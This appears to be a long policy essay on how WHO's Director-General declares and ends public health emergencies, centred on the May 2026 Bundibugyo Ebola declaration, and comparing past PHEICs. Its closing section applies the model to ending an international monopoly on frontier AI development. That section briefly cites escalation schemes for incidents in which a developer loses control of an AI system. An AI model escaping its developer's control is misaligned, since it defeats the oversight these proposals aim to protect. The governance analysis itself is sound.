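| 5 May | WHO learns of the deaths in Mongbwalu |
| 15 May | Tests identify the virus, and Congo and Uganda declare outbreaks |
| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC |
| 19 May | The Emergency Committee meets for the first time |
| 22 May | Tedros issues temporary recommendations |
| 18 August | The committee meets again, and new recommendations follow on 24 August |
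| 17 November | The committee meets a third time, and new recommendations follow on 25 November |

Africa CDC declared a continental emergency on 18 May, a day after WHO. Over mpox in 2024 it had been a day ahead.

### Why Tedros did not wait

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement announcing Tedros's declaration, reports only eight confirmed cases in Ituri, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO argued that the outbreak was probably much larger because more than half of the first samples were positive, at least four health workers had died, and two infected travellers from Congo, with no apparent link between them, had appeared in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours of each other. Two unconnected people are unlikely to carry a rare virus to the same city at almost the same time unless many more are infected where they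 came from.

The statement then explained how the outbreak met the definition of a PHEIC. The event was extraordinary because of its likely size, the uncertainty about it, the fighting in the area and the lack of a vaccine. The virus had already crossed a border. Governments needed to coordinate to find out how far it had spread and to control it.

"I did not do this lightly," Tedros told the World Health Assembly on 19 May, in a speech published by WHO (2026). He said he was "deeply concerned about the scale and speed of the epidemic". The next day he told reporters that it had been "urgent to act immediately" and named five worries, in remarks also published by WHO (2026):

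- the number of suspected cases, by then almost 600
- cases in several urban areas
- deaths among health workers
- heavy movement of people through a mining area where fighting had newly displaced more than 100,000
- the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment

These are good reasons for declaring an emergency quickly, but they do not explain why the committee could not have met first. Chan's H1N1 committee met by telephone the day after she and Mexico's health ministry agreed that there might be an emergency. Doing the same would have delayed Tedros's declaration by a day or two. He may have wanted the declaration in place before health ministers gathered for the Assembly, which opened on 18 May, though he did not give that as a reason.

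In its haste, WHO made a small mistake. The first version of its statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, in someone who had returned from Ituri. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The mistake did not affect the decision, because the two cases in Kampala were enough to show international spread. Had a committee met first, it would probably have received the same wrong information.

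Tedros did not declare a PHEIC over another deadly outbreak at the time, although its patients and contacts involved at least half a dozen governments. Hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, had infected 11 people linked to a cruise ship and killed three of them. He told the Assembly that there was no sign of a larger outbreak. Health officials knew who had been on the ship and had placed them under monitoring or in quarantine, whereas in Ituri nobody knew how many people had Ebola or where they were. The article *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, which compares the two outbreaks, also points to how readily Ebola spreads in households and clinics with weak infection control.

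### Whether he could lawfully act first

WHO based the declaration on Article 12(2), which applies when the affected state agrees that there is an emergency. Read on its own, this paragraph requires the committee's advice only on temporary recommendations.

The legal scholar Reza Khabook reads it this way in *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). He adds that the declaration is still not unilateral, because the Director-General has to consult the affected state.

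Two other provisions support the Director-General. Article 15 requires him to issue temporary recommendations once he has determined that an emergency exists, so the committee's advice on them can come after the declaration. Under Article 48, the committee gives its views at his request, which suggests that he may choose when to ask.

The case against Tedros rests mainly on Article 12(4), which requires him to consider the committee's advice, among other things. On 17 May he had no advice to consider. The term "preliminary determination" in Article 12(2) also supports his critics. A preliminary determination must be made final somehow, and Article 49 provides for a "final determination" after the committee has given its views.

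All eight earlier declarations followed a committee meeting, even when the affected state agreed, as Mexico did in 2009. Before 2026, writers on the Regulations often described the committee's input as a requirement. The news agency dpa wrote more carefully, in a report carried by Bernama (2026), that the Director-General usually waits for the committee.

Past practice is weak evidence that the Director-General must consult the committee before declaring an emergency, because choosing to ask for advice does not show that it was required. Article 12(4) is a more serious obstacle to declaring one first. The best answer is that Article 12(4) lists what the Director-General must weigh, while Articles 12(2) and 12(3) set out the steps he must follow, and he can weigh the committee's advice only if there is some. WHO seems to have taken that view. Its statement mentions the information from the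 two governments, the scientific evidence and the three kinds of risk in Article 12(4), but not the committee's advice.

The statement also omits the Annex 2 questions, which Tedros could have considered immediately. The omission was careless, though the answer to at least three of the four was plainly yes.

On balance the declaration was lawful, provided that both governments agreed to it. WHO's statement says only that Tedros consulted them. They almost certainly agreed, because both had already declared outbreaks, Tedros thanked both for their "frankness in assessing the risk" to other states, and WHO relied on the paragraph that applies when the state agrees. WHO should still have said that they agreed, because without their agreement Article 12(3) would have required the committee to give its views first.

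Whether the declaration was premature now matters little for this epidemic. The committee supported it two days later, and Tedros made a new determination in August after hearing its advice. The question matters more for the next outbreak, when a Director-General and a willing government could point to this precedent for declaring an emergency without advice from outside experts. The danger of a false alarm is limited, because governments usually have reasons not to want a declaration, and a government that objects can still force a committee meeting. But a poor country that needs money might agree too readily, and a committee that meets after the announcement would find it hard to object.

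### What the committee added

Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria chaired the committee, which met on 19 May. Tedros had told the Assembly that the committee would advise on temporary recommendations, but it also considered whether he had been right to declare a PHEIC. He reported the next day that the members agreed the event was a PHEIC and not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) says the committee's advice "aligned" with his determination and mentions no dissent.

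The committee's agreement is less reassuring than it would have been before the declaration. By 19 May Tedros had announced the emergency and explained it to the Assembly, so a committee that disagreed would have had to contradict him publicly during an epidemic. Its agreement therefore does not show that the members were free to refuse, though they probably did agree. The evidence was stronger than in January 2020, when another committee split over COVID-19.

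The committee's influence is easier to see in the recommendations. Because Tedros could not issue temporary recommendations without the committee's advice, the statement of 17 May contained a long list headed "WHO advice", which was to be refined later. The list of 22 May was more detailed and practical. It warned laboratories not to rely on GeneXpert and asked for an urgent check of another testing system in use in the field. It told governments to give food, water and money to people whose movements they restricted, to negotiate safe routes for health workers, and to provide survivors with care and semen testing. WHO staff prepare the drafts, so they may have written much of this.

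WHO also softened its advice on borders. On 17 May it had written that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, and that such measures "have no basis in science". Five days later Tedros wrote only that suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries was not recommended "at the time". The softer wording was easier to defend, because Article 43 lets states go beyond WHO's advice if they have evidence. It also left governments that had already imposed bans with less to justify.

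### Why it was not a pandemic emergency

Tedros also had to decide whether the epidemic was a pandemic emergency, the higher level for a disease that spreads widely, strains health systems and disrupts societies. This question had not arisen for a new emergency before, though the polio committee had answered it in January for polio, an existing emergency.

WHO said that the event did not meet the criteria but did not explain why, either in its statement, in Tedros's remarks of 20 May, or in the statement on the committee's first meeting.

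All four conditions must hold, and the most likely explanation is that the outbreak did not meet the first, which requires that the disease has spread widely to and within several states or is at high risk of doing so. By 17 May officials had confirmed the virus in two countries, and by 22 May Uganda had found no spread from its two imported cases. WHO rated the global risk as low.

The conclusion was sound, even though WHO rated the risk to the region as high and described Congo's neighbours as being at high risk of further spread. Infected travellers may well reach a country without the virus spreading widely there, because countries that find Ebola patients quickly can usually stop it, as Uganda later did. But WHO missed a chance to explain how it interprets a new and vague test, so the next Director-General will have less guidance.

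The decision had few legal consequences, because WHO's duty to work for fair access to medicines and vaccines applies in any PHEIC. Its other effects are harder to judge, although the word "pandemic" would probably have drawn more money and more travel bans.

At the August meeting Tedros again found that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, despite the number of deaths. The first condition for a pandemic emergency concerns spread across several states, so an epidemic could kill many thousands of people in one country without meeting it.

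### The emergency continues without Uganda

WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that when the committee met again on 18 August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. The members commended Uganda's rapid control of the virus but considered the growth and geographic expansion of the epidemic in Congo "of grave concern". Tedros then determined that the epidemic in Congo was still a PHEIC. Uganda was no longer named in the committee's title or in his determination.

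WHO thus seems to have removed Uganda from the emergency without a formal termination. The Regulations describe how to end a PHEIC, but not how to end it for one state while it continues in another. By then Uganda had gone 33 days without a new case, short of the 42 that countries normally wait before declaring an Ebola outbreak over. The change was sensible and spared Uganda some of the stigma, but it would have been clearer if WHO had said whether Uganda was still part of the emergency.

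WHO issued new recommendations on 24 August, aimed chiefly at Congo, the only country in the group with community transmission. WHO called for a single national plan covering all government departments and outside partners, and added a section on social measures, mass gatherings and travel within the country. It also warned that an effective vaccine or treatment, if one arrived, would not replace basic public health work. Strictly counted, the May recommendations had passed their three-month limit two days earlier.

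According to a WHO (2026) notice with data to late August, nobody knew whether Ervebo, the vaccine against the more common Ebola virus, protects people against Bundibugyo virus. WHO wanted a clinical trial to run alongside wider use of the vaccine.

The committee's third meeting, on 17 November, kept the emergency in force, according to RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026). The revised advice was for Congo to do more in places where new infections were appearing and to diagnose patients sooner, and for other countries to strengthen checks on travellers who might have been exposed. On 27 November, WHO (2026) summarised the recommendations as a call for better security and faster research, to address the same two problems it had identified in May.

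### What speed achieved

Tedros declared the emergency 12 days after WHO first heard of the illness and two days after tests identified it. Chan had waited 138 days after WHO announced the West African outbreak, and Tedros had waited 350 days after the health ministry announced the one in eastern Congo. Critics had blamed WHO for both delays. Although WHO declared this emergency quickly, the virus infected more than three times as many people as in the eastern Congo epidemic.

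Most of the delay came before WHO could act. The virus spread for about five weeks before a laboratory identified it, and WHO knew of the deaths for only the last ten days. Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved at most two days, while a laboratory near Mongbwalu that could recognise Bundibugyo virus would have saved weeks.

The declaration could do little by itself. Congo had confirmed 51 cases by 20 May. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* reports 1,460 confirmed cases by 1 July, including 102 health workers, and 452 deaths. Better testing accounted for some of this growth. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), with data to 23 August, describes sustained transmission and high mortality more than three months into the response. The November case total was almost eight times the July total, though it may include probable cases as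 well as confirmed ones.

Insecurity was one reason. Fighting and displacement delayed health workers' access to communities, and people attacked teams trying to bury the dead safely. At the start of July, health workers in Ituri and North Kivu were following up only about four in five of the more than 10,800 known contacts of patients. An infected person among the rest could start a new chain of cases before anyone noticed. A PHEIC gives WHO no means to stop a war, and the committee could only advise governments to negotiate safe passage.

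Pay was another weakness. In both its lists of advice in May, WHO told the governments to pay health workers on time, with hazard pay where appropriate. It probably repeated this because late pay was a familiar problem. Unpaid nurses may stay at home or move to private clinics, where infection control is often worse. But WHO's advice came with no funding, so the governments had to find the money themselves.

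Tedros released $3.9 million in the first days from WHO's contingency fund, which did not exist in 2014. This was a useful start, but small beside the $98 million that WHO had needed for six months of work in eastern Congo in 2019. The United States, which had been WHO's largest contributor, had also cancelled about 80% of the global health grants of its aid agency, USAID. Khabook reports that thousands of community health workers lost their jobs as a result, and that American officials learned of the outbreak only after it had crossed a border. He attributes the late warning to these cuts, which is plausible, though a test that could not detect the virus would also have delayed it. The European Union sent €15 million and 100 tonnes of supplies, and Germany pledged about €160 million in broader development aid to the two countries over two years. Field coordinators still reported that they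 could not meet the need.

Governments also repeated the travel bans of 2014. Within days the United States barred nationals of Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although South Sudan had not reported a case. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days and linked the measure to the football World Cup. Nationality is a poor guide to infection. One of the first confirmed patients was an American who had been working in Congo, and a Congolese citizen living in Europe posed no special risk. Khabook doubts that such bans meet Article 43's proportionality test, and he is probably right. The United States also arranged to build a quarantine centre for its own citizens on a military base in Kenya without involving Kenya's health authorities, but a Kenyan court suspended the plan.

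The fast declaration had some value because it alerted Congo's neighbours while Uganda had only two known cases. The early warning may have helped Uganda contain the virus, although Uganda had found both patients itself and had long experience of Ebola. The declaration also showed other governments that reporting an outbreak could bring a quick response from WHO, but the entry bans gave them a reason not to report the next one.

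## What the cases share and where they differ

Directors-General have declared nine emergencies under the present Regulations and ended seven of them.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length | Committee's view on declaring | Stated ground for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 472 days | In favour | No longer an extraordinary event needing immediate international action |
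| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | Over 12 years | Unanimously in favour | None yet |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 599 days | Unanimously in favour | Transmission no longer extraordinary, low risk of spread, countries able to respond |
| Zika and birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 291 days | In favour | Link to birth defects established, long-term programme needed |
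| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 345 days | In favour, after advising against it three times | Outbreak over |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 1,191 days | Unanimously in favour, a week after a split | No longer "unusual or unexpected" |
| Mpox, first | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 292 days | Nine against, six in favour | Far fewer cases, remaining problems long-term |
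| Mpox, second | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 387 days | In favour | Sustained fall in cases and deaths |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still in force | Over six months | In favour, two days after the declaration | None yet |

The seven emergencies that have ended lasted a median of 387 days. The longest, COVID-19, lasted about four times as long as the shortest, Zika. The polio emergency is ongoing and has already lasted longer than the other seven combined, which total just under ten years.

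The number of deaths does not explain well how long each emergency lasted. H1N1 probably killed more than ten times as many people as Ebola did in West Africa, but its emergency was four months shorter. The length depended more on what officials were waiting for. They waited for the known chains of infection to die out before ending the two Ebola emergencies. For H1N1 they waited for a winter in the southern hemisphere, for Zika for research, and for COVID-19, towards the end, for the arrangements that would replace the emergency. The polio committee is in effect waiting for eradication.

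Only the emergency in eastern Congo ended with no known cases left. In the other six, the disease was still infecting people, and the committee judged that it had become familiar or manageable. No Director-General has yet ended an emergency under the amended rule, which requires deciding whether the event still meets the definition of a PHEIC. The reasons for ending the H1N1, COVID-19 and two Ebola emergencies would probably satisfy that rule. The reasons given for mpox would need fuller explanation, because a fall in cases and a need for long-term management do not show which part of the definition the event no longer met.

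### Why some declarations came faster

Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, compared H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika to find what delayed collective action after an outbreak began. They separated delays caused by weak surveillance from those caused by slow political mobilisation, and considered seven hypotheses about what lengthens or shortens these delays. Slow political mobilisation accounted for almost twice as much delay as weak surveillance, according to York University's *York U research explains why global responses to pandemics are too slow* (2018).

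More severe diseases and those affecting more countries did not seem to draw faster responses. H1N1 was the least severe of the three diseases but drew the fastest response. Chan declared the H1N1 emergency when three countries had infections, but Zika had reached 21 countries before she declared the emergency linked to it. The three cases better fitted the hypotheses that responses come faster when the disease is new, when the outbreak falls outside a holiday period, and when American citizens are infected. Hoffman said that each declaration came within days of the first American infections. According to the university's account, a direct impact on Americans may be a necessary condition for a global response.

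Three cases can only suggest such a condition, and Hoffman and Silverberg offered their hypotheses as a starting point for further tests. The other emergencies allow a rough test. COVID-19 fits, since the United States confirmed its first case nine days before the declaration. The Ebola emergency of 2026 may fit too, because one of the first confirmed patients was an American, though Tedros relied on the two infected travellers in Kampala. The others do not fit. Chan declared the polio emergency, and Tedros the one in eastern Congo, without any known American patient. In 2022 mpox had been in the United States for two months before Tedros acted, and in 2024 he acted before anyone had found the new variant there. MERS, the lung disease first identified in 2012, reached the United States in May 2014 and never became a PHEIC.

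American infections are therefore not a necessary condition. They may still speed up a response, as they probably did over West Africa, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes. An infected American is also evidence that a virus has crossed a border, and in 2009 American laboratories helped identify the new influenza virus.

The balance between political and technical delay also changed in at least one case. In 2026 most of the delay came before laboratories identified the Ebola virus, and Tedros then acted within two days. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* attributes such early action to the memory of the West African epidemic, which gave institutions strong incentives to be cautious about Ebola. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that WHO learned a lesson about Ebola in particular. Two years earlier Tedros had been much slower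 to respond to the changes in mpox.

### Whether the reasons fit the rules

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) covers all 66 statements from committee meetings on nine events, from H1N1 to the first weeks of COVID-19, and records which of the three conditions in the definition each statement relied on. Lawrence Gostin, who had criticised several of the committees' decisions, co-wrote the paper.

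They found that committees interpreted all three conditions inconsistently. Committees called H1N1 and Zika extraordinary partly because little was known about the viruses, but they did not use the word for MERS or, in January 2020, for COVID-19, both caused by new viruses. The polio committee counted the pilgrimage to Mecca as a risk of international spread, but the MERS committee did not, even though Saudi Arabia had most of the MERS cases. For H1N1, polio and West African Ebola, it was enough that the event needed international coordination. But when Ebola broke out in Congo's Équateur province in 2018, the committee decided that a PHEIC was unnecessary because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive".

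Some committees' stated reasoning did not match their conclusions. In its first statement on Zika, the committee recommended declaring a PHEIC without explicitly mentioning any of the three conditions. In 2016 the committee on yellow fever, which had broken out in Angola, found a risk to other states and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration.

The study covers only what WHO published, not its press conferences, where officials sometimes explained more. It therefore shows inconsistency only in the written reasons, and the decisions themselves may have been more consistent. But governments have little besides those written reasons to help them judge whether WHO applied its rules fairly.

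A later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, covers 101 statements on ten events up to November 2023. It confirms the inconsistency but also finds improvement, more in declarations than in endings. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the first mpox committee was the first to discuss all three conditions in substance. But that committee did not go through the conditions when it advised ending the emergency in May 2023, and the COVID-19 committee listed all three only at its last meeting.

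The two studies disagree about the 217-word statement that followed the first H1N1 meeting. Mullen and colleagues recorded that the committee had found all three conditions met, while the later study reports no explicit mention of an extraordinary event. One researcher coded the later study by hand, and both teams had to decide how much a vague sentence implied. Their disagreement suggests that WHO's statement was not clear enough.

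Lawyers have been harsher. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) argues that WHO failed to interpret and apply the criteria properly over COVID-19. Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott had made a wider case for transparency in BMJ Global Health in 2019, during the Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo. Before that epidemic, committees that advised against a declaration wrote that the conditions for a PHEIC were not met, or that the event did not constitute one. In October 2018 the committee on eastern Congo wrote that a PHEIC "should not be declared at this time", which gave advice about what to do instead of reporting a finding about the event. The committee's later argument that a declaration would bring no "added benefit" followed from this change.

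### MERS and the other refusals

MERS is the longest-running example of a threat that a committee watched closely but never called an emergency. A coronavirus related to the one behind SARS causes the disease. People catch it from camels and, mostly in hospitals, from one another, and about a third of known patients have died. WHO was first notified in September 2012, but Chan did not convene a committee until July 2013. The members asked for more information, met again eight days later, and did not recommend a PHEIC. They met ten times, the last in September 2015.

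The committee's main reasons for not recommending an emergency declaration over MERS were that the virus was not spreading continuously between people and that outbreaks stayed largely within hospitals, but by then it had reached many countries. In 2015 one returning traveller started an outbreak in South Korea that infected 186 people and killed 38, the largest outside the Middle East. In its final statement the committee warned that countries would remain "at significant risk for further outbreaks" and said they had to work together.

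By mid-2015 MERS probably met the definition of a PHEIC, since a new and lethal virus was crossing borders and the committee was asking for international cooperation. The committee's refusal to call it one seems to have done little harm. By May 2020 MERS had killed 876 people, slightly fewer than Ebola had killed in West Africa by the day Chan declared that emergency. The committee was right that the virus was unlikely to cause a large epidemic, but it never explained which condition MERS therefore failed to meet. Its regular meetings and statements also worked as a kind of alert, without the travel bans that a PHEIC might have brought.

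Committees have advised against declaring an emergency in six events. MERS, yellow fever in 2016 and Ebola in Équateur in 2018 never became PHEICs. The other three did, after delays of nine months for Ebola in eastern Congo, one week for COVID-19 and one month for mpox. A committee's advice against declaring has been a poor guide to whether an emergency would follow, partly because committees were judging early, when the evidence was thin. For eastern Congo, however, they kept advising against a declaration well past that stage.

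### Who has held the power

The Director-General has the legal power to decide, but for most of the period since 2009 has followed the committee's advice. Counting the meetings in Mullen and colleagues' tally and the two on mpox in 2022, committees met 19 times without supporting a declaration, and the Director-General went along with them 18 times. The exception was July 2022, when Tedros declared the first mpox emergency against the view of the committee's majority. All seven endings followed the committee's advice, and no Director-General has kept an emergency in place when the committee wanted to end it.

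Jee (2020), a member of the committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that WHO had declared the emergency on the basis of the committee's recommendations.

These figures overstate the committees' influence because they include only the times a Director-General asked for advice. A committee cannot convene itself, and Directors-General never convened one for the cholera epidemic in Haiti, the Fukushima nuclear accident or the use of chemical weapons in Syria, all of which could have raised the question of whether to declare an emergency. Chan's long delay over West Africa came before the committee first met, and the committee then took two days to agree. The Director-General also chooses the members and supplies much of their information, which may partly explain any agreement between the Director-General and a committee.

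Until 2022, the Director-General decided whether and when to consult the emergency committee, and the committee's advice largely determined whether an emergency was declared. Since then, Tedros has twice declared an emergency without the committee's prior support, in July 2022 and May 2026. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) cites Clare Wenham and Eccleston-Turner's view that the 2022 decision was an attempt to reassert WHO's authority after COVID-19 had damaged trust in it. That may have been one motive, but the rising number of cases is enough to explain the decision.

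This independence makes accountability more important. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) ask who holds WHO accountable for its emergency decisions. The Regulations provide little accountability beyond the Assembly's political influence.

A Director-General is unlikely to end an emergency against the Emergency Committee's advice any time soon. Declaring one against advice risks a false alarm, but a Director-General who ended one that way would be blamed for deaths in any later wave and would have little to gain.

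### Whether emergency powers outlast their cause

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019) that international organisations such as the UN Security Council, the European Union and WHO have responded to crises by stretching the limits of their authority. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* that emergency powers make it easier to treat the next problem as a security threat too.

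Kreuder-Sonnen's *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations) describes two outcomes for such powers: a ratchet, in which they become permanent, and a rollback, in which a backlash reduces them. Both have happened at WHO. It went beyond its rules during SARS, and the Assembly then wrote many of the new powers into the 2005 Regulations. After the criticism over H1N1, WHO lost some of its influence, and its new guidance separated governments' plans from its influenza phases.

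In *To tier or not to tier*, Zhang and Guo (2025) see WHO's powers ratcheting up again after COVID-19. Tedros called the disease a pandemic in March 2020 without any basis in the Regulations, and the 2024 amendments turned this practice into a legal power to determine a pandemic emergency. Zhang and Guo add that WHO's new duties on access to medicines in effect give it further powers. For example, to assess what countries need, WHO has to examine how companies produce and distribute health products worldwide, and governments have to support this work.

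The claim that emergency powers outlast their cause raises two questions, whether each emergency ends and whether WHO's authority grows from one emergency to the next. The record on the first is mostly reassuring, since WHO has ended seven emergencies, six of them while the disease was still present. One likely reason is that a PHEIC brings no budget and no power to compel, so WHO has little to lose by ending one. *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014), written two weeks after the Ebola declaration of August 2014, described WHO's declarations as authoritative in practice even though WHO can only recommend measures. The travel bans that followed showed how easily governments could ignore the recommendations issued with the Ebola declaration.

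Polio is the main evidence that a time limit in the Regulations has not been enough to make WHO end its temporary recommendations, at least while governments were content for them to continue. WHO renewed the polio recommendations past the two-Assembly limit in Article 15(3), and it did the same for COVID-19.

WHO's authority has grown a little, while its political support has weakened. Zhang and Guo are right that the amendments created a new formal power, but negotiators refused to give WHO a lower level of alert, and eleven states rejected the amendments. The United States and Argentina have gone further and announced that they are leaving the organisation. Zhang and Guo also consider the 2020 pandemic declaration proven necessary and effective, but the record of COVID-19 does not clearly support this.

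### An intermediate alert

The reform critics propose most often is a level of alert below the PHEIC, which would give committees more options than yes or no. Zhang and Guo trace the proposal's history. The Stocking panel, which reviewed WHO's response to Ebola, recommended it in 2015, and a Review Committee endorsed it the next year, but WHO's later strategic plans left it out. Members of the COVID-19 committee asked for it in January 2020, and Tedros agreed that the existing choice was too restrictive. In 2021 another Review Committee concluded that a formal intermediate alert would not solve the underlying problem of governments failing to act.

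Governments returned to the idea when they began negotiating the amendments in 2022. Some proposed a traffic-light system, and the negotiators considered a scale from a public health alert through the PHEIC to a pandemic. The chairs' draft reduced the lowest level to an "early action alert", under which the Director-General would give information and non-binding advice about events that fell short of a PHEIC. By the final text the chairs had cut this to "enhanced action advice", but governments adopted no intermediate level. The only level they added, the pandemic emergency, is above the PHEIC.

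The argument for a middle level of alert is that it would have suited several events over which committees hesitated, including MERS, COVID-19 on 23 January 2020 and mpox in June 2022. It would also let WHO publish a warning without claiming that an event met the full definition of an emergency.

Zhang and Guo object that WHO can already warn countries without a new, lower alert. It publishes outbreak reports, shares risk assessments with governments on a restricted website, and could write guidelines for graded warnings under Article 11 of the Regulations. They also argue that a lower alert would not raise money, since even the mpox PHEIC did not bring African countries the vaccines they needed. The first argument is convincing, but the second is flawed because it would count equally against having a PHEIC.

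A better objection is that a middle level would let a divided committee avoid the harder decision. The members who refused to declare an emergency in eastern Congo feared travel bans, and they would probably have chosen the middle level and stayed there. Governments might have imposed the bans anyway. In January 2020, an intermediate alert would have come a week before the full one, and most governments did little in response to the full one. The negotiators were probably right to reject a middle level.

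Regional alerts are another way to divide the scale. Zhang and Guo oppose them because WHO did not design its regions for managing outbreaks, and separate alerts could fragment the response and weaken the duty of countries elsewhere to help. Evaborhene argues that Africa has already shown the value of its own system. After the continental declaration on mpox in 2024, the African Union released $10.4 million, and Africa CDC reached an agreement with the European Union and the manufacturer Bavarian Nordic to distribute 200,000 doses of vaccine. He also expects the African procedure to be faster, but the record does not yet show this. Africa CDC declared an emergency a day before WHO for mpox and a day after it for Ebola in 2026. As he acknowledges, African governments still depend on foreign companies for vaccines, so a regional alert also has to persuade people outside the region.

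### Published votes and reasons

Mullen and colleagues want every statement to give the evidence on each of the three conditions in turn. They also want committees to include experts in global health law, who had not previously served on them. Other researchers want WHO to explain how committees reach a decision, since outsiders do not know whether they need unanimity, consensus or a majority. WHO illustrated the problem in 2022 when it treated two divided mpox meetings differently.

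The usual objection is that members would speak less freely. Many work for governments or public institutes, and a member who voted to declare an emergency in a powerful country might suffer for it at home. A published margin could also make it harder for the Director-General, who makes the final decision under the Regulations, to overrule a mistaken majority.

WHO could meet most of this concern by publishing how many committee members took each side without naming them. Tedros did this in July 2022 without losing the committee's cooperation. Writing out the reasons would not take too long either. On the day WHO declared the Ebola emergency, 17 May 2026, it published a statement explaining how the outbreak met each condition.

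A more serious problem is that published reasons may not be the real ones. In 2019 the committee on eastern Congo admitted that it was worried about the effects of a declaration, which let others criticise its reasoning. If committees had to justify every decision by the three conditions, members with the same worry could write that the event was not extraordinary and leave out their concern about travel bans. The rule would still be worth having, but it would work best if committees could also state their concerns about consequences in a separate part of the report.

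### Fixed criteria for ending

The amended Regulations give a test for ending an emergency, but the test is as vague as the definition it refers to. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* recommends using one standard interpretation of the definition when declaring, continuing and ending emergencies. It also suggests that an ordinary PHEIC could require only an "unusual or unexpected" event, leaving "extraordinary" for pandemic emergencies. That would need another amendment and could make emergencies last longer, since an event can remain unusual after it stops being extraordinary.

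Numerical criteria would let governments know what they were working towards and make it harder to prolong an emergency out of habit. The polio committee's rules for individual countries are an example.

No single numerical threshold for ending an emergency fits every disease. Forty-two days without a case is a sensible rule for Ebola but wouldn't work for influenza, which comes back every year. Case counts can also mislead, as they did for COVID-19 when countries tested less and for mpox in 2023 when the epidemic in Congo was growing. A Director-General who had promised to end an emergency at a certain number might then have to break the promise or end the emergency at the wrong time.

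Criteria written for each event would avoid some of these problems, especially if the committee published them in the first months and explained any later changes. The nearest precedent is the mpox committee's June 2022 list of developments that should prompt a new assessment. The list gave members a common basis for discussion when they met again, but they still disagreed. Criteria probably can't do more than that when members disagree about the purpose of declaring an emergency.

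An automatic end date would be simpler. The emergency would lapse unless the Director-General renewed it, and those who wanted to continue it would have to make the case. That might have ended the COVID-19 emergency sooner. It would probably have made no difference to the polio emergency, which has been extended at every review.

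## Could an official of this kind certify that exclusive AI development may end?

Some researchers want governments to give one international body a temporary monopoly on building the most capable AI systems, so that rival companies and countries would stop racing and scientists would have time to learn how to control the technology. Governments that agreed to this would need a way to decide when other developers could start again. WHO's procedure is a possible model, because a WHO official formally ends an international emergency after hearing from experts and the states concerned.

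No monopoly on AI development exists today, and governments share no forum that could create one. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes how China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, while the United States relied on executive power and proposals from its own companies, without a treaty.

### How AI researchers have used the health regulations

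Several writers on AI have borrowed from the IHR, mainly to decide when an incident needs international attention. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) models its scheme on the list of diseases that states must always report, such as smallpox. Officials would escalate an incident at once, without waiting for proof of harm, if an AI system had helped someone with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, if someone had stolen a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or if its developer had lost control of it. The paper tests the scheme on ten incidents and variations on them. Five of the ten went to the international level, three were discarded, and two received an "alert", the kind of middle level that governments refused to add to the IHR.

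*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the life of a type of AI incident into six phases, like those of an epidemic, and allows a type to return to an earlier phase when a safeguard stops working. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the IHR and the conventions on civil aviation and nuclear accidents among its precedents. Global Business Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency.

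The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the closest of these ideas to a PHEIC declaration. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended such a treaty. Governments would agree in advance to pause AI development if their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI systems, judged the risks unacceptable (announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*).

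All of these proposals deal with raising an alarm. None appears to use the PHEIC as a model for ending an AI monopoly, so the comparison below is not taken from them.

### How the proposals would end the restrictions

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the plainest case for a monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing. They suggested 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps that chips carry out during training. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would restrict exports of advanced chips. The consortium's researchers would first build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, then slowly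 move on to stronger ones. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

That rule governs the consortium's own work. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain when outsiders could resume, or who would decide. They hope the consortium will lay the groundwork for long-term regulation, which suggests that something might one day replace it. In the meantime, they expect to lower the computing limit as algorithms improve, which would extend the ban to more projects.

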